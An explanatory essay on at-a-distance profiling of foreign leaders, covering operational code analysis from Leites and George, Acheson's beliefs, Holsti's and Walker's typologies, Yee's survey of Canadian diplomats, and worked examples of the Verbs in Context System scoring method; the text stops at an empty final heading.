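# Operational Code Analysis and At-a-Distance Profiling of Foreign Leaders

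## What is profiling a leader at a distance, and when could it work?

At-a-distance profiling means inferring a person's beliefs, traits or motives from speeches, writings, biography and witness accounts, without examining the person. Governments use it to anticipate foreign leaders' decisions, and scholars of foreign policy use it to explain those decisions afterwards. The modern practice began in the Second World War, when the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, commissioned Walter Langer to write a psychological study of Adolf Hitler. Langer's team had Hitler's writings and speeches, films of rallies, medical reports, secret intelligence, and the accounts of defectors and others who had met him, according to Dekleva's *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century* (2018). After the war, the American government knew little about the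 men who ran the Soviet Union, and scholars looked for ways to study them from afar, as Breuning recounts in *Investigating Leaders* (2022). The psychiatrist Jerrold Post, who joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1965, founded a unit there that profiled foreign leaders for American policymakers, including Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat, whom Jimmy Carter brought together at Camp David.

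An analyst can count missiles in satellite photographs and estimate their range, but cannot tell from this what the person who commands them will do. *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Renshon and Renshon, 2008) gives the example of Anthony Eden, the British prime minister who went to war with Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956. Britain was far stronger than Egypt, but a comparison of their forces does not explain the decision. Eden believed that Britain was in decline relative to other powers and had to act to remain a great power.

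A leader will not sit for an interview with a foreign government's psychologist. A former CIA analyst who spent more than a decade studying Afghanistan's leaders describes the work of profiling in The Cipher Brief's *Profiling Leaders From Afar, To Anticipate the World's Next Moves* (2024). Analysts often have few first-hand accounts of their subject, and closed societies are the hardest cases. Analysts ask what the leader did in earlier situations, how family and upbringing shaped his or her outlook, and whether anyone in the inner circle might break away. Officials with no training in psychology make similar guesses all the time, but The Strategist's *Inside the minds of power* (2025) calls such efforts piecemeal and inconsistent.

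### From words to thoughts to actions

Every method of profiling a leader at a distance involves inferring beliefs from the leader's words and then predicting actions from those beliefs, and either step can be wrong. For example, suppose a president says in speech after speech that a neighboring state cannot be trusted. The analyst infers that the president believes the neighbor is hostile, and therefore predicts that the president will reject the neighbor's offer of talks.

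Inferring a leader's thoughts from their words fails if the words belong to someone else or serve some other purpose. A speechwriter may have drafted the speech, a translator may have lost its nuances, or the president may be talking tough to please voters. Breuning notes that most quantitative work uses English texts, including translations, which can distort the original. Several studies have compared prepared with spontaneous remarks, and public with private ones, and according to Breuning they support using speech as evidence but don't settle the matter. Words may also reflect the moment more than the person. Researchers have used the complexity of a leader's language both as a measure of stable personality and as a signal that a crisis or a surprise attack is near. These uses conflict, because a measure that changes with events is a less reliable guide to lasting character.

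Analysts also add their own errors. Dekleva warns of hindsight and cultural bias, and points out that psychologists developed many of their tests on white, Western men, so norms for leaders from other cultures may not exist.

Predicting a leader's actions from their thoughts is no safer. Alexander George, the political scientist who turned the study of leaders' beliefs into a usable method, considered beliefs an important influence on decisions, but only one of several. A president who distrusts a neighboring country may still accept talks because the army is weak or coalition partners insist. Leaders also learn and change their minds.

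Errors accumulate along the chain of inference. If an analyst reads a leader's belief correctly four times in five, and a correctly read belief leads to the expected act four times in five, the whole inference holds only 64 percent of the time. Hostile speeches might still regularly precede hostile acts even if they reveal nothing about private belief, for instance because governments prepare the public before they fight. A score based on speeches could then forecast well even if the analyst was wrong about the leader's beliefs. A method's forecasts and its readings of belief therefore need separate tests.

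Methods of profiling fall into three families, according to what the analyst looks for:

- **Beliefs.** A leader's operational code is the set of beliefs the leader holds about what politics is like and how best to act in it. Researchers first reconstructed it by reading widely and answering a fixed list of questions, which George (1967), in *The "Operational Code"*, divided into those about the nature of politics and those about means and goals; most now let a computer score the leader's verbs.
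- **Traits and motives.** Here the analyst looks for lasting features of personality, such as distrust of others or a need for power, usually by counting kinds of words. The best-known scheme is Leadership Trait Analysis, in which the psychologist Margaret Hermann scores seven traits from a leader's spoken words.
- **Life history.** Post's political personality profile combines childhood, career, relationships, health, beliefs and style in one written portrait. It relies on witnesses and on the judgment of the person who writes it far more than on any score.

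### When the person makes a difference

Profiling a leader is useful only if leaders affect what states do, and many scholars of international relations have held that they matter little. In their view, a state's power and position largely determine how it behaves, whoever governs it. Kenneth Waltz, the most influential of them, also argued that human nature cannot explain why wars come and go, because it stays the same while war and peace alternate. Byman and Pollack (2001) reply in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men* that people differ greatly in aggression, greed and appetite for risk, so human nature is not constant, and differences between leaders could account for differences between wars.

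That reply shows only that character could matter. To decide when it does, political scientists still use a distinction from Fred Greenstein's *The Impact of Personality on Politics* (1967). Greenstein asked whether events would have come out the same without the person's action (action dispensability), and whether a different person in the same position would have acted the same way (actor dispensability). A profile helps to predict an outcome only when the action mattered and another person would have acted differently. If the action made no difference, understanding the leader doesn't help to predict the outcome, and if anyone in that office would have done the same, an analyst can forecast the action from the office without a profile.

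Byman and Pollack open with a case that meets both conditions. In January 1762 Prussia was close to defeat by France, Austria and Russia. Then the Russian empress Elizabeth, who loathed Prussia, died. Her successor Peter, who idolized the Prussian king Frederick the Great, at once made peace and called the Russian armies home, and Prussia survived. The withdrawal clearly mattered, since the remaining allies never regained their advantage. The decision also depended on the person, since Peter held the same throne in the same war as Elizabeth and made the opposite choice. An envoy who knew that Peter admired Frederick had better grounds for a forecast than one who knew only the size of the Russian army.

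Byman and Pollack concede that the example is extreme. Usually no such substitution takes place, so the analyst has to imagine one. Greenstein recommends doing this by asking how the other people available at the time would have behaved in comparable circumstances. This test is rough and depends on knowing who the alternatives were and what they wanted. Greenstein also warns that it is circular to argue that a situation was open to one person's influence merely because one person changed it.

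It would help to know beforehand when a leader's character is likely to affect decisions. Ole Holsti, a political scientist who studied the beliefs of American secretaries of state, named several such conditions in the 1970s: new situations, ambiguous information, stress, and few constraints on the person who decides. In a new situation, the leader has no routine to follow. Ambiguous information allows several readings, and the leader's existing beliefs help determine which one the leader accepts. A leader with few constraints can turn a personal choice into state policy without much bargaining. Hermann's list, as reported in American Foreign Relations' *Decision Making Survey of fpa theoretical approaches*, overlaps heavily with Holsti's and adds very high stakes and long-term planning. Byman and Pollack add conflict between institutions and times of great change.

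Researchers have used such conditions to choose their cases. Stephen Walker's *The Interface Between Beliefs and Behavior* (1977) compared Henry Kissinger's academic writings with his bargaining over Vietnam. Walker justified the choice partly on the grounds that Kissinger stood at the top of the American foreign policy hierarchy while advisers recommended competing policies. Much of the present interest in profiling also comes from concern with leaders who face few constraints. *Bringing the Leader Back In*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, ties the need for profiling to the return of personalist rule, in which one leader dominates the state.

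Stress is the most doubtful of Holsti's conditions. According to a summary on E-IR, a website for students of international relations, Holsti held that deadlines and long strain make people less tolerant of ambiguity, narrow their search for solutions and push them toward stereotypes. Laboratory work gives this some support. Renshon and Renshon describe an experiment in which people under threat of electric shock tended to offer answers before they had considered all the options. In another, two groups had the same amount of time for a task, but the group told it would have to hurry came up with fewer alternatives. These results show that people under pressure consider fewer options, but they don't show that people fall back on the particular beliefs an analyst has charted. Some scholars hold the opposite view, that leaders think more carefully when the stakes are highest. Individuals also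 differ. In one study of leaders in crises, the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko was the only leader whose complexity of thought rose.

Profiles are hard to test because a leader's character should matter most in new and ambiguous situations, which have the fewest precedents to check a forecast against. Success in ordinary years therefore doesn't show that a method will work in a crisis.

### What counts as a successful prediction

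A forecast deserves credit only if it names a specific event and a date, and if the analyst wrote it down beforehand. The forecast "The president will order troops across the border before June 30" can turn out false, but almost no event could refute "The president is proud and will react badly to humiliation." Writing the forecast down beforehand matters because a reader who knows how the story ended can find signs of it in nearly any biography.

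Much of the literature on leaders does not meet this standard, and some of it isn't meant to. Dekleva, a psychiatrist who has published many such profiles and worked with Post on some, acknowledges that nobody has rigorously measured the outcomes of Post's work. Post made predictions, some of them wrong, but put more weight on helping negotiators understand the leader they are dealing with. That is a legitimate aim, but its success would show in better negotiations, which are much harder to score than forecasts.

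A forecast must also be more accurate than a guess based on the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs across similar cases. Lists of examples tend to leave this rate out. Byman and Pollack name several aggressive or vainglorious rulers, from Louis XIV to Hitler, who repeatedly went to war. They admit in a footnote that other rulers may have had the same traits but stayed at peace, and so never became known for them. Without counting those rulers, nobody can say how much the traits raise the chance of war.

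A success rate on its own can be very misleading. In an invented set of 100 tense disputes, 95 end in peace and 5 in war. Three forecasters predict the outcome of each dispute. Two are profilers, and the third knows nothing about the leaders and always predicts peace.

| Forecaster | Correct war warnings (of 5 wars) | False alarms (of 95 peaceful cases) | Correct calls (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
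| Always says "peace" | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Profiler A | 0 | 5 | 90 |
| Profiler B | 3 | 8 | 90 |

A profiler can be right 90 percent of the time and still be worthless. Suppose war breaks out in 5 of 100 cases, so that always predicting peace would be right 95 percent of the time. Profiler A misses all five wars and raises five false alarms, which gives a hit rate of 90 percent. Profiler B has the same hit rate but knows something, because war follows 3 of B's 11 warnings, about 27 percent, when the base rate is 5 percent. Compared with always predicting peace, B catches three wars but raises eight false alarms, so B is worth listening to if missing a war does more than about 2.7 times the damage of a false alarm.

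A profile's predictive value also depends on the base rate it is compared with. For a leader with a long record, the natural comparison is the simple guess that the leader will do what he or she did last time. A profile that doesn't improve on that guess describes the leader's character but adds no predictive power.

Many of the studies of leaders report a correlation coefficient, written r, instead of a hit rate. It expresses how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, for example the hostility in twenty leaders' speeches and the number of threats each leader's government made. To calculate it, a researcher restates every number as a distance above or below the average of its own set, measured in standard deviations (the usual size of the spread), multiplies each leader's two distances, and averages the products:

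r = average of (standardized speech score × standardized threat score)

If the leaders with the most hostile speeches also made the most threats, most products are positive and r approaches +1. If they made the fewest threats, r approaches −1. When r is near 0, a straight line through the data would be little help in guessing one number from the other. The square of r is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that can be accounted for by a straight-line relationship with the other, so an r of 0.3 accounts for 9 percent.

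A correlation (r) is easier to judge by comparing two leaders. If r is 0.3 and both sets of numbers follow a bell curve, there is about a 60 percent chance that the leader with the more hostile speeches also made more threats, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. At r = 0.5, the chance is 67 percent. Although the two profilers in the table have identical hit rates, r is about 0.36 for Profiler B and slightly below zero for Profiler A.

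Even a high correlation does not show that beliefs caused the actions. An ongoing war makes a leader's speeches more hostile and also produces more threats, so both would rise together even if the leader's character had nothing to do with either. To rule this out, a researcher has to use speeches from before the conflict began or compare leaders who faced similar situations.

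## What is an operational code, and how did Leites and George build it?

In 1946 Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, helped devise a plan for the international control of atomic energy. The plan rested on the hope that a reasonable American offer might win Moscow over, according to McLellan's study of Acheson's beliefs, *The "Operational Code" Approach to the Study of Political Leaders* (1971). The Soviet Union rejected the version Washington proposed, and talks over Germany and Eastern Europe went little better. Soviet delegates would repeat one position for months, insult the other side, and then sometimes give way without warning. American negotiators needed to know whether an insult meant the talks were over, and whether to answer a concession with one of their own.

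The Air Force was then funding the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that had begun a large program of work on Soviet leadership, strategy and economics. Nathan Leites, a social scientist born in Saint Petersburg, had joined RAND in 1949, according to MDWiki's *Nathan Leites*. In August 1950 he completed a report of about 100 pages on the Politburo, the small committee that ran the Soviet Communist Party. McGraw-Hill published it the next year as *The Operational Code of the Politburo* (Leites, 1951). A much longer book, *A Study of Bolshevism*, followed in 1953.

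### Rules of conduct and the fears behind them

Leites studied the Bolsheviks, the faction with which Lenin took power in 1917, to identify the rules they thought a party had to follow to act effectively, rather than to explain communist theory. He drew his evidence from Lenin's and Stalin's writings. When either man praised a decision, condemned a comrade's blunder or justified a retreat, the passage implied a rule, and Leites looked for rules that recurred. For the 1953 book he also read Dostoevsky, Chekhov and other Russian writers, looking for the attitudes that the Bolsheviks had grown up among and turned against.

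The best-known maxim is the Russian phrase *kto–kogo* ("who–whom"), short for the question of who will destroy whom. A party that sees politics this way has no reason to believe in lasting compromise, so it treats an agreement as a pause and a friendly gesture as a maneuver. "Push to the limit" meant pressing on for as long as the opponent yielded, so a Western concession made in goodwill would probably bring a further demand. "Know when to stop" meant not letting success draw the party so far forward that a stronger enemy would hit back. "Avoid adventures" forbade gambling the regime's survival, however large the prize. Leites also found a rule in favor of rudeness, on the theory that abuse makes the weaker side look strong and determined. If he was right, insults during negotiations were a tactic and did not have to end the talks.

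Advice of this kind was useful to a negotiator, but it is hard to turn into a forecast. The maxims "push to the limit" and "know when to stop" fit almost anything Moscow might do, since the first covers an advance and the second a retreat. They rule out an action only if the analyst can say beforehand where the limit is. That depends on how much danger Stalin's Politburo saw in a given week, and an analyst could not learn this from the writings of Lenin, who died in 1924. Those writings also fill dozens of volumes, so a reader who collects passages that support a rule needs to count the passages against it too.

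*A Study of Bolshevism* added a psychoanalytic explanation of why these rules appealed to the people who followed them. The educated Russians of nineteenth-century fiction are often moody, talkative and idle, and they brood about guilt and death. Leites argued that the Bolsheviks had made themselves into the opposite. They were busy, suspicious and unsentimental, and distrusted their own feelings as much as their enemies. Psychoanalysts call this a reaction formation, in which a person holds down an unwanted impulse by cultivating its reverse. Leites saw a fear of annihilation beneath this behavior. He thought the Bolsheviks believed that a party that was not gaining control would be destroyed, so it could never have enough control over its opponents, its members or the course of events.

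The rules can be tested against records of negotiations, for example by checking whether Soviet delegates raised their demands after a concession. The character study needs different evidence, and nobody could psychoanalyze Lenin to get it. The fear of annihilation also has a simpler explanation. The Bolsheviks had been hunted by the tsar's police for years, and after 1917 they fought a civil war in which foreign armies joined their enemies. People with that history might expect destruction without any unconscious conflict.

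### George's ten questions

Few scholars took up Leites's approach. When Alexander George returned to it at RAND some fifteen years later, in a 1967 memorandum, he called it "neglected" in his subtitle. In a revised version, published as an article in 1969, he attributed the neglect partly to *A Study of Bolshevism* itself, which combined history, culture, character and political rules so closely that other researchers could not see how to study anyone else in the same way.

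George therefore separated the beliefs from the psychoanalysis, for practical reasons. A political scientist without clinical training can work out what a leader believes from speeches, writings and decisions, and then compare those beliefs with what the leader did. Someone with the right training can still ask afterwards what private needs the beliefs serve. George did not object to psychology itself, and had written a psychological biography of Woodrow Wilson with his wife, Juliette George.

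The other change was to make the scheme general. George took the issues on which the old Bolsheviks had built their outlook and restated them as questions that every political leader has to answer somehow. A liberal American and a Soviet communist would give different answers, but to the same list. Five questions concern philosophical beliefs, about what the political world is like:

- P-1: Is political life basically harmonious or a struggle, and what are one's opponents like?
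- P-2: Can one be hopeful about realizing one's deepest political aims?
- P-3: How far is the political future predictable?
- P-4: How much control can a person have over the course of history?
- P-5: How much depends on chance?

Five more concern instrumental beliefs, about how to act in that world:

- I-1: How should one choose goals? For example, should one aim for the best outcome or for what seems attainable?
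- I-2: How should one pursue them, step by step or in one all-out effort?
- I-3: How should one judge, limit and accept risks?
- I-4: When is the right time to act?
- I-5: What are the different means, such as force, persuasion or trade, good for?

The two halves are supposed to connect. A leader who thinks the future is predictable and controllable has a reason to plan precisely and commit resources early, while one who thinks chance plays a large role has a reason to keep reserves and avoid commitments that are hard to undo. Thirty years later, Walker, Schafer and Young (1999) still used George's questions to study the first President Bush and Bill Clinton in *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World*, though they answered the questions by scoring the verbs in the presidents' speeches.

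In the 1969 article, George called the inherited term "operational code" a misnomer because it suggests a set of recipes that a leader looks up and applies. In his account, beliefs act earlier and more loosely, affecting which events a leader notices, how the leader interprets them, and which responses seem worth considering. Because beliefs are only one of several influences on a decision, an analyst who knows the code can narrow the range of likely decisions but usually cannot predict the exact one.

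### Dean Acheson's answers

Scholars soon used the questions to profile individual leaders. Ole Holsti published a study of John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, in 1970, and David McLellan published one of Acheson, Truman's secretary of state from 1949 to 1953, the next year. McLellan had unusually good access. He read Acheson's speeches and some of his private communications, interviewed Acheson's friends and law partners, and spent six months in Acheson's law offices going through papers and talking with him.

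Acheson changed his mind about the nature of the opponent (P-1). A student of McLellan's coded 65 remarks in which Acheson described Soviet motives and behavior. The typical words were "delay," "block" and "obstruct" until January 1947, but "force," "subvert" and "destroy" by 1949. The harsh terms peaked after war broke out in Korea in 1950, then became less common in early 1951. Acheson had moved from seeing the Soviet Union as an obstacle to seeing it as a menace, but he did not think in either period that war was unavoidable or coexistence impossible.

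Acheson's optimism (P-2) was conditional. He pointed out that the non-communist countries had two-thirds of the world's people and three-quarters of its productive power, so the chances of peace were good if they used these advantages wisely. In 1952, with his term nearly over, he was still warning Americans against the feeling that destiny favored them. He was modest about control over events (P-4), saying in 1949 that the United States could help those who were trying to help themselves, but "we cannot make a world, as God did, out of chaos."

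Together these answers suggest a policy. If the opponent is aggressive but not bent on war, time favors the stronger economies, and Washington cannot remake other societies, it makes sense to build up allies first and bargain later. Acheson set out such a strategy in the spring of 1950, under the phrase "situations of strength." It also makes sense to avoid overreaching. Acheson declined to back the Chinese nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek in 1949–50 and helped keep the Korean War limited. McLellan attributes both choices to Acheson's concern for opinion in Asia and the wider world, so they are compatible with the code, but other beliefs and pressures could also have produced them.

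In May 1950, by contrast, Acheson agreed to give economic and military aid to the governments that France had set up in Indochina, and so to support a colonial war. McLellan says this violated Acheson's own strategic reasoning, but Acheson accepted it to secure French support for NATO. An analyst who knew only Acheson's beliefs about Asia would have forecast a refusal and been wrong, because France's demands outweighed those beliefs.

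The portrait also shows how a leader can interpret new events to fit an existing belief. In November 1950 and again in March 1952, Moscow made proposals on the future of Germany. Acheson was determined to treat them as delaying tactics and did what he could to stop them from holding up West German rearmament. McLellan, writing in 1971, thought nobody could tell whether the offers were genuine until the Soviet archives opened. Holsti had found a similar habit in Dulles in a 1962 article. When Soviet behavior became less hostile, Dulles took it as evidence of Soviet weakness and kept his low opinion of Soviet intentions. Such a belief is valuable for forecasting because it indicates how the leader will receive the next offer, whether or not it is sincere.

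Acheson's earlier change of mind shows how quickly a profile can go out of date. In the spring of 1946, he thought a fair proposal might win Moscow over, and he disliked Churchill's Iron Curtain speech. A profile written then would have been out of date within a year, after crises over Iran, Turkey, Yugoslavia and Greece. McLellan notes another shift after Acheson left office, when his remarks showed much less regard for foreign opinion than before.

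### Sorting leaders into types

A portrait of this kind depends on its author. In November 1950 an editorial in *Life* magazine complained that Acheson had never acknowledged a fundamental conflict between communism and freedom. Yet by the count of McLellan's student, Acheson's language about the Soviet Union was at its harshest in this same period. The speeches support both readings, because Acheson condemned Soviet conduct but also accepted that the United States would have to live alongside a communist state. The editors gave more weight to the second point, and somebody counting hostile words would give more to the first. The count also rests on one student's judgment, and McLellan does not report that a second reader coded the same remarks.

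Herbert Yee, who later surveyed Canadian diplomats, partly blamed George's wording for the problem. He says in *Correlates and Dimensions of the "Operational Code" Belief Systems* that such abstract questions invite widely different interpretations, and that most of the case studies were therefore descriptive and hard to compare. One scholar might answer P-1 with a remark about human nature and another with one about Soviet foreign policy.

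Holsti tried to fix this in the 1970s, first with guidelines for coding the beliefs and then, in 1977, with a typology. He sorted leaders into six types by whether they thought conflict was temporary or permanent and where they thought it came from, both of which are part of their answer to P-1.

| Main source of conflict | Conflict is temporary | Conflict is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Human nature | A | D |
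| The character of particular states | B | E |
| The international system | C | F |

Holsti treated a leader's view of the nature of politics as a "master belief" from which many of the others should follow. Type A leaders think that wars grow out of misunderstanding and overreaction, so Holsti expected them to favor restraint and early talks. Type B leaders blame aggressive states and think appeasement encourages them, so he expected them to favor firmness. Type C leaders see reform of the international system as the remedy, for example through stronger institutions. If the scheme worked, an analyst could identify a leader's type from a few well-documented beliefs and infer the rest from the type.

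In the 1980s Stephen Walker reduced the six types to four by merging D, E and F into a single type, DEF. Leaders of these three types disagree about why conflict is permanent, but they draw much the same conclusions from it, that goals should be limited and that states should balance one another's power. The merger makes classification easier because the analyst no longer has to decide whether a pessimist blames human nature, nationalism or the lack of a world government. Some leaders still don't fit neatly into one type. Acheson's view of the Soviet Union after 1947 looks like type B, for example, while his doubts about how far anyone can improve the world would suit DEF.

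Others sorted the same leaders differently. In *Decision-Making in National Security Affairs*, Crawford (1985), an American army major, spread George's ten questions over 24 scales and compared three secretaries of state with three models of decision-making. He classified Acheson as "analytic," a man who weighs options; Dulles as "cognitive," a man who fitted new information to his existing beliefs; and James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state before George Marshall, as "cybernetic," or guided by simple routines. These results are weaker than they look because Crawford chose the three men expecting each to match one of the models, and he checked only Byrnes against the historical record. There was no operational code study of Byrnes, so Crawford worked from a psychological biography.

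### Do the beliefs hang together?

Holsti's typology assumes that a person's answer to one question constrains the answers to the others. Yee tested this in 1977 by sending questionnaires to 400 Canadian foreign service officers, half posted abroad and half in Ottawa. Ninety-two replied. The analysis covered 30 beliefs, each measured on a seven-point scale, such as one running from "politics is conflictual" to "politics is harmonious."

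Most of the beliefs were only weakly related to one another. The thirty beliefs form 435 pairs, and most of the correlations Yee thought strong enough to discuss were between 0.3 and 0.4. Officers who saw politics in general as conflictual tended to see the international system the same way, but the correlation between even these two similar beliefs was only 0.37, so one accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in the other. The strongest correlation he discusses, 0.50, was between expecting Canada's role in the world to shrink and pessimism about its foreign policy goals.

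Yee then ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. A master belief should have shown up as one large group, but he found eleven small ones, none of which accounted for more than a tenth of the variation. Beliefs about the nature of politics formed one of the groups, but their ties to other beliefs were too weak to support Holsti's idea that everything else follows from them. Many of the groups also mixed philosophical with instrumental beliefs, so they did not match George's division of the code into those two halves.

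Some of this weakness may come from the survey. The response rate was 23 percent, officers complained that the questions were abstract and oversimplified, and Yee admits that he could not tell whether they had understood the questions as he intended. Answers to a vague question are partly noise, and noise pulls correlations toward zero. Yee dropped questions he judged unreliable, but his check would not have caught this noise. He split the completed questionnaires at random into two piles and compared their median answers, which can match even if every officer would answer differently the following week.

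A bigger difficulty is that Yee compared people with one another, whereas George was interested in how one person's beliefs fit together. Suppose two officers both think that politics is a struggle. One concludes that a small country should act boldly, the other that it should keep out of the way. Each has a coherent outlook, but across the pair, believing in struggle does not predict tactics. Weak correlations among 92 officers are therefore compatible with a tightly organized code in each of them, and Yee's findings do not undermine a careful portrait of Acheson or Dulles. They are a more serious problem for the typology, because an analyst can use it to infer a leader's unknown beliefs from the known ones only if the same beliefs go together in most people, and among these diplomats they mostly did not.

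Beliefs also varied with posting and rank. About two-thirds of officers serving abroad thought Canada's foreign policy came mainly from its own needs and wishes, compared with slightly more than a third of those in Ottawa. About half of junior officers thought the broad course of history was predictable, while fewer than a third of senior officers did. Yee takes this as evidence that posting and rank shape beliefs. A single survey cannot establish that, because the senior officers also belonged to an older generation and the service may have sent its more confident people abroad.

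Following one person over time avoids that problem. Yee cites Johnson (1977), who compared the American senator Frank Church's operational code in 1956 with his code in 1972. Church's fundamental beliefs had lasted, with a few exceptions, but many of his 1972 instrumental beliefs, those about how to act, seemed to come from the Vietnam War and the thaw in relations with Moscow. An analyst still relying on the 1956 speeches in 1972 would have understood Church's general outlook well enough, but would have been least reliable on his instrumental beliefs, which bear most directly on decisions.

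## How is a leader's speech turned into belief scores?

Two scholars could read the same speeches, answer George's ten questions differently, and have no way to settle who was right. In the 1990s Stephen Walker, Mark Schafer and Michael Young replaced the scholar's reading with a count. Their *Systematic Procedures for Operational Code Analysis* (1998) set out the Verbs in Context System (VICS), in which a coder records who does what to whom for each verb in a speech. Formulas then turn the tally into answers to George's questions. The method treats politics as people and states exercising power over one another. A leader who mostly describes others as attacking and threatening presumably thinks the political world is hostile.

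The 1998 article applied the method to Jimmy Carter. His scores were consistent across issues for three years, then shifted significantly after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, while his support for human rights held steady. This result is reassuring because any useful measure should detect such a public change of mind. But the test was easy, and a much cruder count of hostile words might have detected the change too.

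### Coding a sentence

The coder looks for transitive verbs, meaning verbs with an object, and asks of each one who is acting. "Self" covers the speaker and the speaker's state, so an American president's "I," "we" and "the United States" all count as self. Everyone else, ally or enemy, is "other." The coder then decides whether the verb describes cooperation or conflict, and whether it describes a deed or only words. These two decisions nearly fix the verb's place on a six-step scale:

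| | Conflict | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Deeds | Punish (−3) | Reward (+3) |
| Strong words | Threaten (−2) | Promise (+2) |
| Milder words | Oppose or resist (−1) | Appeal or support (+1) |

Each coded verb is called an attribution. A chapter by VICS's developers in Post's edited handbook, *The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders* (2003), uses an example from Carter's address of January 4, 1980, in which he said that Soviet forces had invaded Afghanistan. The Soviet forces are "other," and an invasion is a hostile deed, so the attribution is other, −3. The coder also records the tense, the target (Afghanistan), whether the matter is foreign or domestic, and the conflict it belongs to. If a verb fits none of the six categories or has no political target, the coder gives it a zero and excludes it.

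Dyson and Parent (2018), in *The operational code approach to profiling political leaders*, work through a sentence of Vladimir Putin's about Chechnya: "We are using force against the bandits, not the people." "We" is self and using force is a hostile deed, so the attribution is self, −3. With only one verb to count, the instrumental scores are quick to calculate:

- I-1, the direction of strategy, is the share of cooperative verbs minus the share of hostile ones: 0 − 1 = −1.
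- I-2, the intensity of tactics, is the average scale value divided by 3: −3 / 3 = −1.
- I-3, risk orientation, is 1, because all the verbs fall in one category.
- I-4, flexibility, is 0, because there is no mixture of cooperation and conflict or of words and deeds.
- I-5, the usefulness of each means, is 1 for punishment and 0 for the other five.

Dyson and Parent print 0 for I-2 and call it "very hostile," but their own formula gives −1, and 0 would mean an even balance. The slip may come from a sentence in their article that gives I-2 a range from 0 to 1, where 0 would be the hostile end. Nobody else acts in the sentence, so P-1, P-2, P-3 and P-5 have no value. The formula for P-4 would give 1, the maximum for personal control, though Dyson and Parent leave all the philosophical beliefs blank. Because a single verb drives almost every score to an extreme, the sentence can illustrate the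 arithmetic but is not evidence about Putin.

Human coders learn the scheme quickly. For their 1999 study of Bush and Clinton, Walker and colleagues trained coders for about six hours on speeches with known codes, until they reached 90 percent agreement. In continuing checks on random sets of 20 attributions, agreement generally averaged 90 percent. That is well above chance. In the averages Dyson and Parent report for mainstream leaders, about half of a leader's own verbs are appeals or expressions of support, and two coders guessing in the reported proportions would agree only about a third of the time. Still, at 90 percent agreement, coders differ on about two verbs in every 20, and a short speech may not contain many more than 20.

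### From fifteen verbs to ten beliefs

Suppose a coder keeps 15 verbs from a president's speech about a tense region. Ten describe actions by other states or leaders, and five describe actions by the president or the president's own state.

| Who acts | Punish −3 | Threaten −2 | Oppose −1 | Appeal or support +1 | Promise +2 | Reward +3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
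| Self | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Two of the indexes, P-3 and I-3, need a measure of how widely the verbs spread across the six categories. VICS uses the index of qualitative variation (IQV):

IQV = (1 − sum of squared shares) × 6/5

The term in brackets, 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, is the chance that two verbs drawn at random with replacement fall in different categories. With six categories this chance can't exceed 5/6, so multiplying by 6/5 makes the scale run from 0, when all verbs fall in one category, to 1, when they are spread evenly.

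For the ten "other" verbs the shares are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Their squares add up to 0.24, so the IQV is 0.76 × 1.2 = 0.912. For the five "self" verbs the shares are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the squares add up to 0.44, and the IQV is 0.56 × 1.2 = 0.672. The rest is division and subtraction:

| Index | Belief and range | Formula | The invented speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-1 | Nature of politics: hostile (−1) to friendly (+1) | Share of cooperative minus share of hostile verbs, other | (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.20 |
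| P-2 | Prospects for one's goals: pessimistic (−1) to optimistic (+1) | Average scale value, other, divided by 3 | (2 / 10) / 3 = 0.07 |
| P-3 | Political future: unpredictable (0) to predictable (1) | 1 − IQV, other | 1 − 0.912 = 0.09 |
| P-4 | Own control over events: low (0) to high (1) | Self verbs divided by all verbs | 5 / 15 = 0.33 |
| P-5 | Role of chance: small (0) to large (1) | 1 − (P-3 × P-4) | 1 − (0.088 × 0.333) = 0.97 |
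| I-1 | Strategy: conflict (−1) to cooperation (+1) | Share of cooperative minus share of hostile verbs, self | (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.60 |
| I-2 | Tactics: intense conflict (−1) to intense cooperation (+1) | Average scale value, self, divided by 3 | (3 / 5) / 3 = 0.20 |
| I-3 | Risk: averse (0) to accepting (1) | 1 − IQV, self | 1 − 0.672 = 0.33 |
| I-4a | Flexibility between cooperation and conflict: low (0) to high (1) | 1 − difference between the two shares, self | 1 − (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.40 |
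| I-4b | Flexibility between words and deeds: low (0) to high (1) | 1 − difference between the two shares, self | 1 − (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.80 |
| I-5 | Usefulness of each of the six means (0 to 1) | Each category's share of self verbs | Appeal 0.60, reward 0.20, punish 0.20, others 0 |

Some of these formulas follow George's questions closely. A leader who describes other states as mostly helpful probably does think of politics as fairly friendly. In other formulas, the link between the score and the belief is less obvious. The score for risk (I-3) is high when a leader always acts in the same way, which sounds more like caution. Walker and colleagues explain that others can exploit a leader who always cooperates, so such a leader accepts a risk that a less predictable one avoids. The score for optimism (P-2) depends entirely on how strongly others cooperate in the leader's descriptions of them.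 Dean Acheson's optimism rested instead on the people and industry of the non-communist countries. In 1950 he constantly described the Soviet Union as subverting and destroying, so a count of his verbs would probably have made him look like a pessimist.

The control score (P-4) also depends on the topic. A president reporting on a foreign earthquake or a war between two other countries will use many "other" verbs and appear to feel powerless, while the same president listing the government's achievements will appear in control. The role of chance (P-5) hardly varies because P-3 is usually low, which makes its product with P-4 tiny and keeps P-5 near 1. Dyson and Parent report averages of 0.96 for mainstream leaders and 0.98 for the leaders of rogue states.

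All these scores come from 12 counts, six for self and six for other, and some of them are necessarily correlated. P-1 and P-2 use the same verbs, one with weights and one without. I-4a is always 1 minus the absolute value of I-1, as with 0.40 and 0.60 here. VICS scores therefore can't easily settle Yee's question of whether political beliefs cohere, because part of any agreement between the scores comes from how they are calculated.

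### High or low compared with whom?

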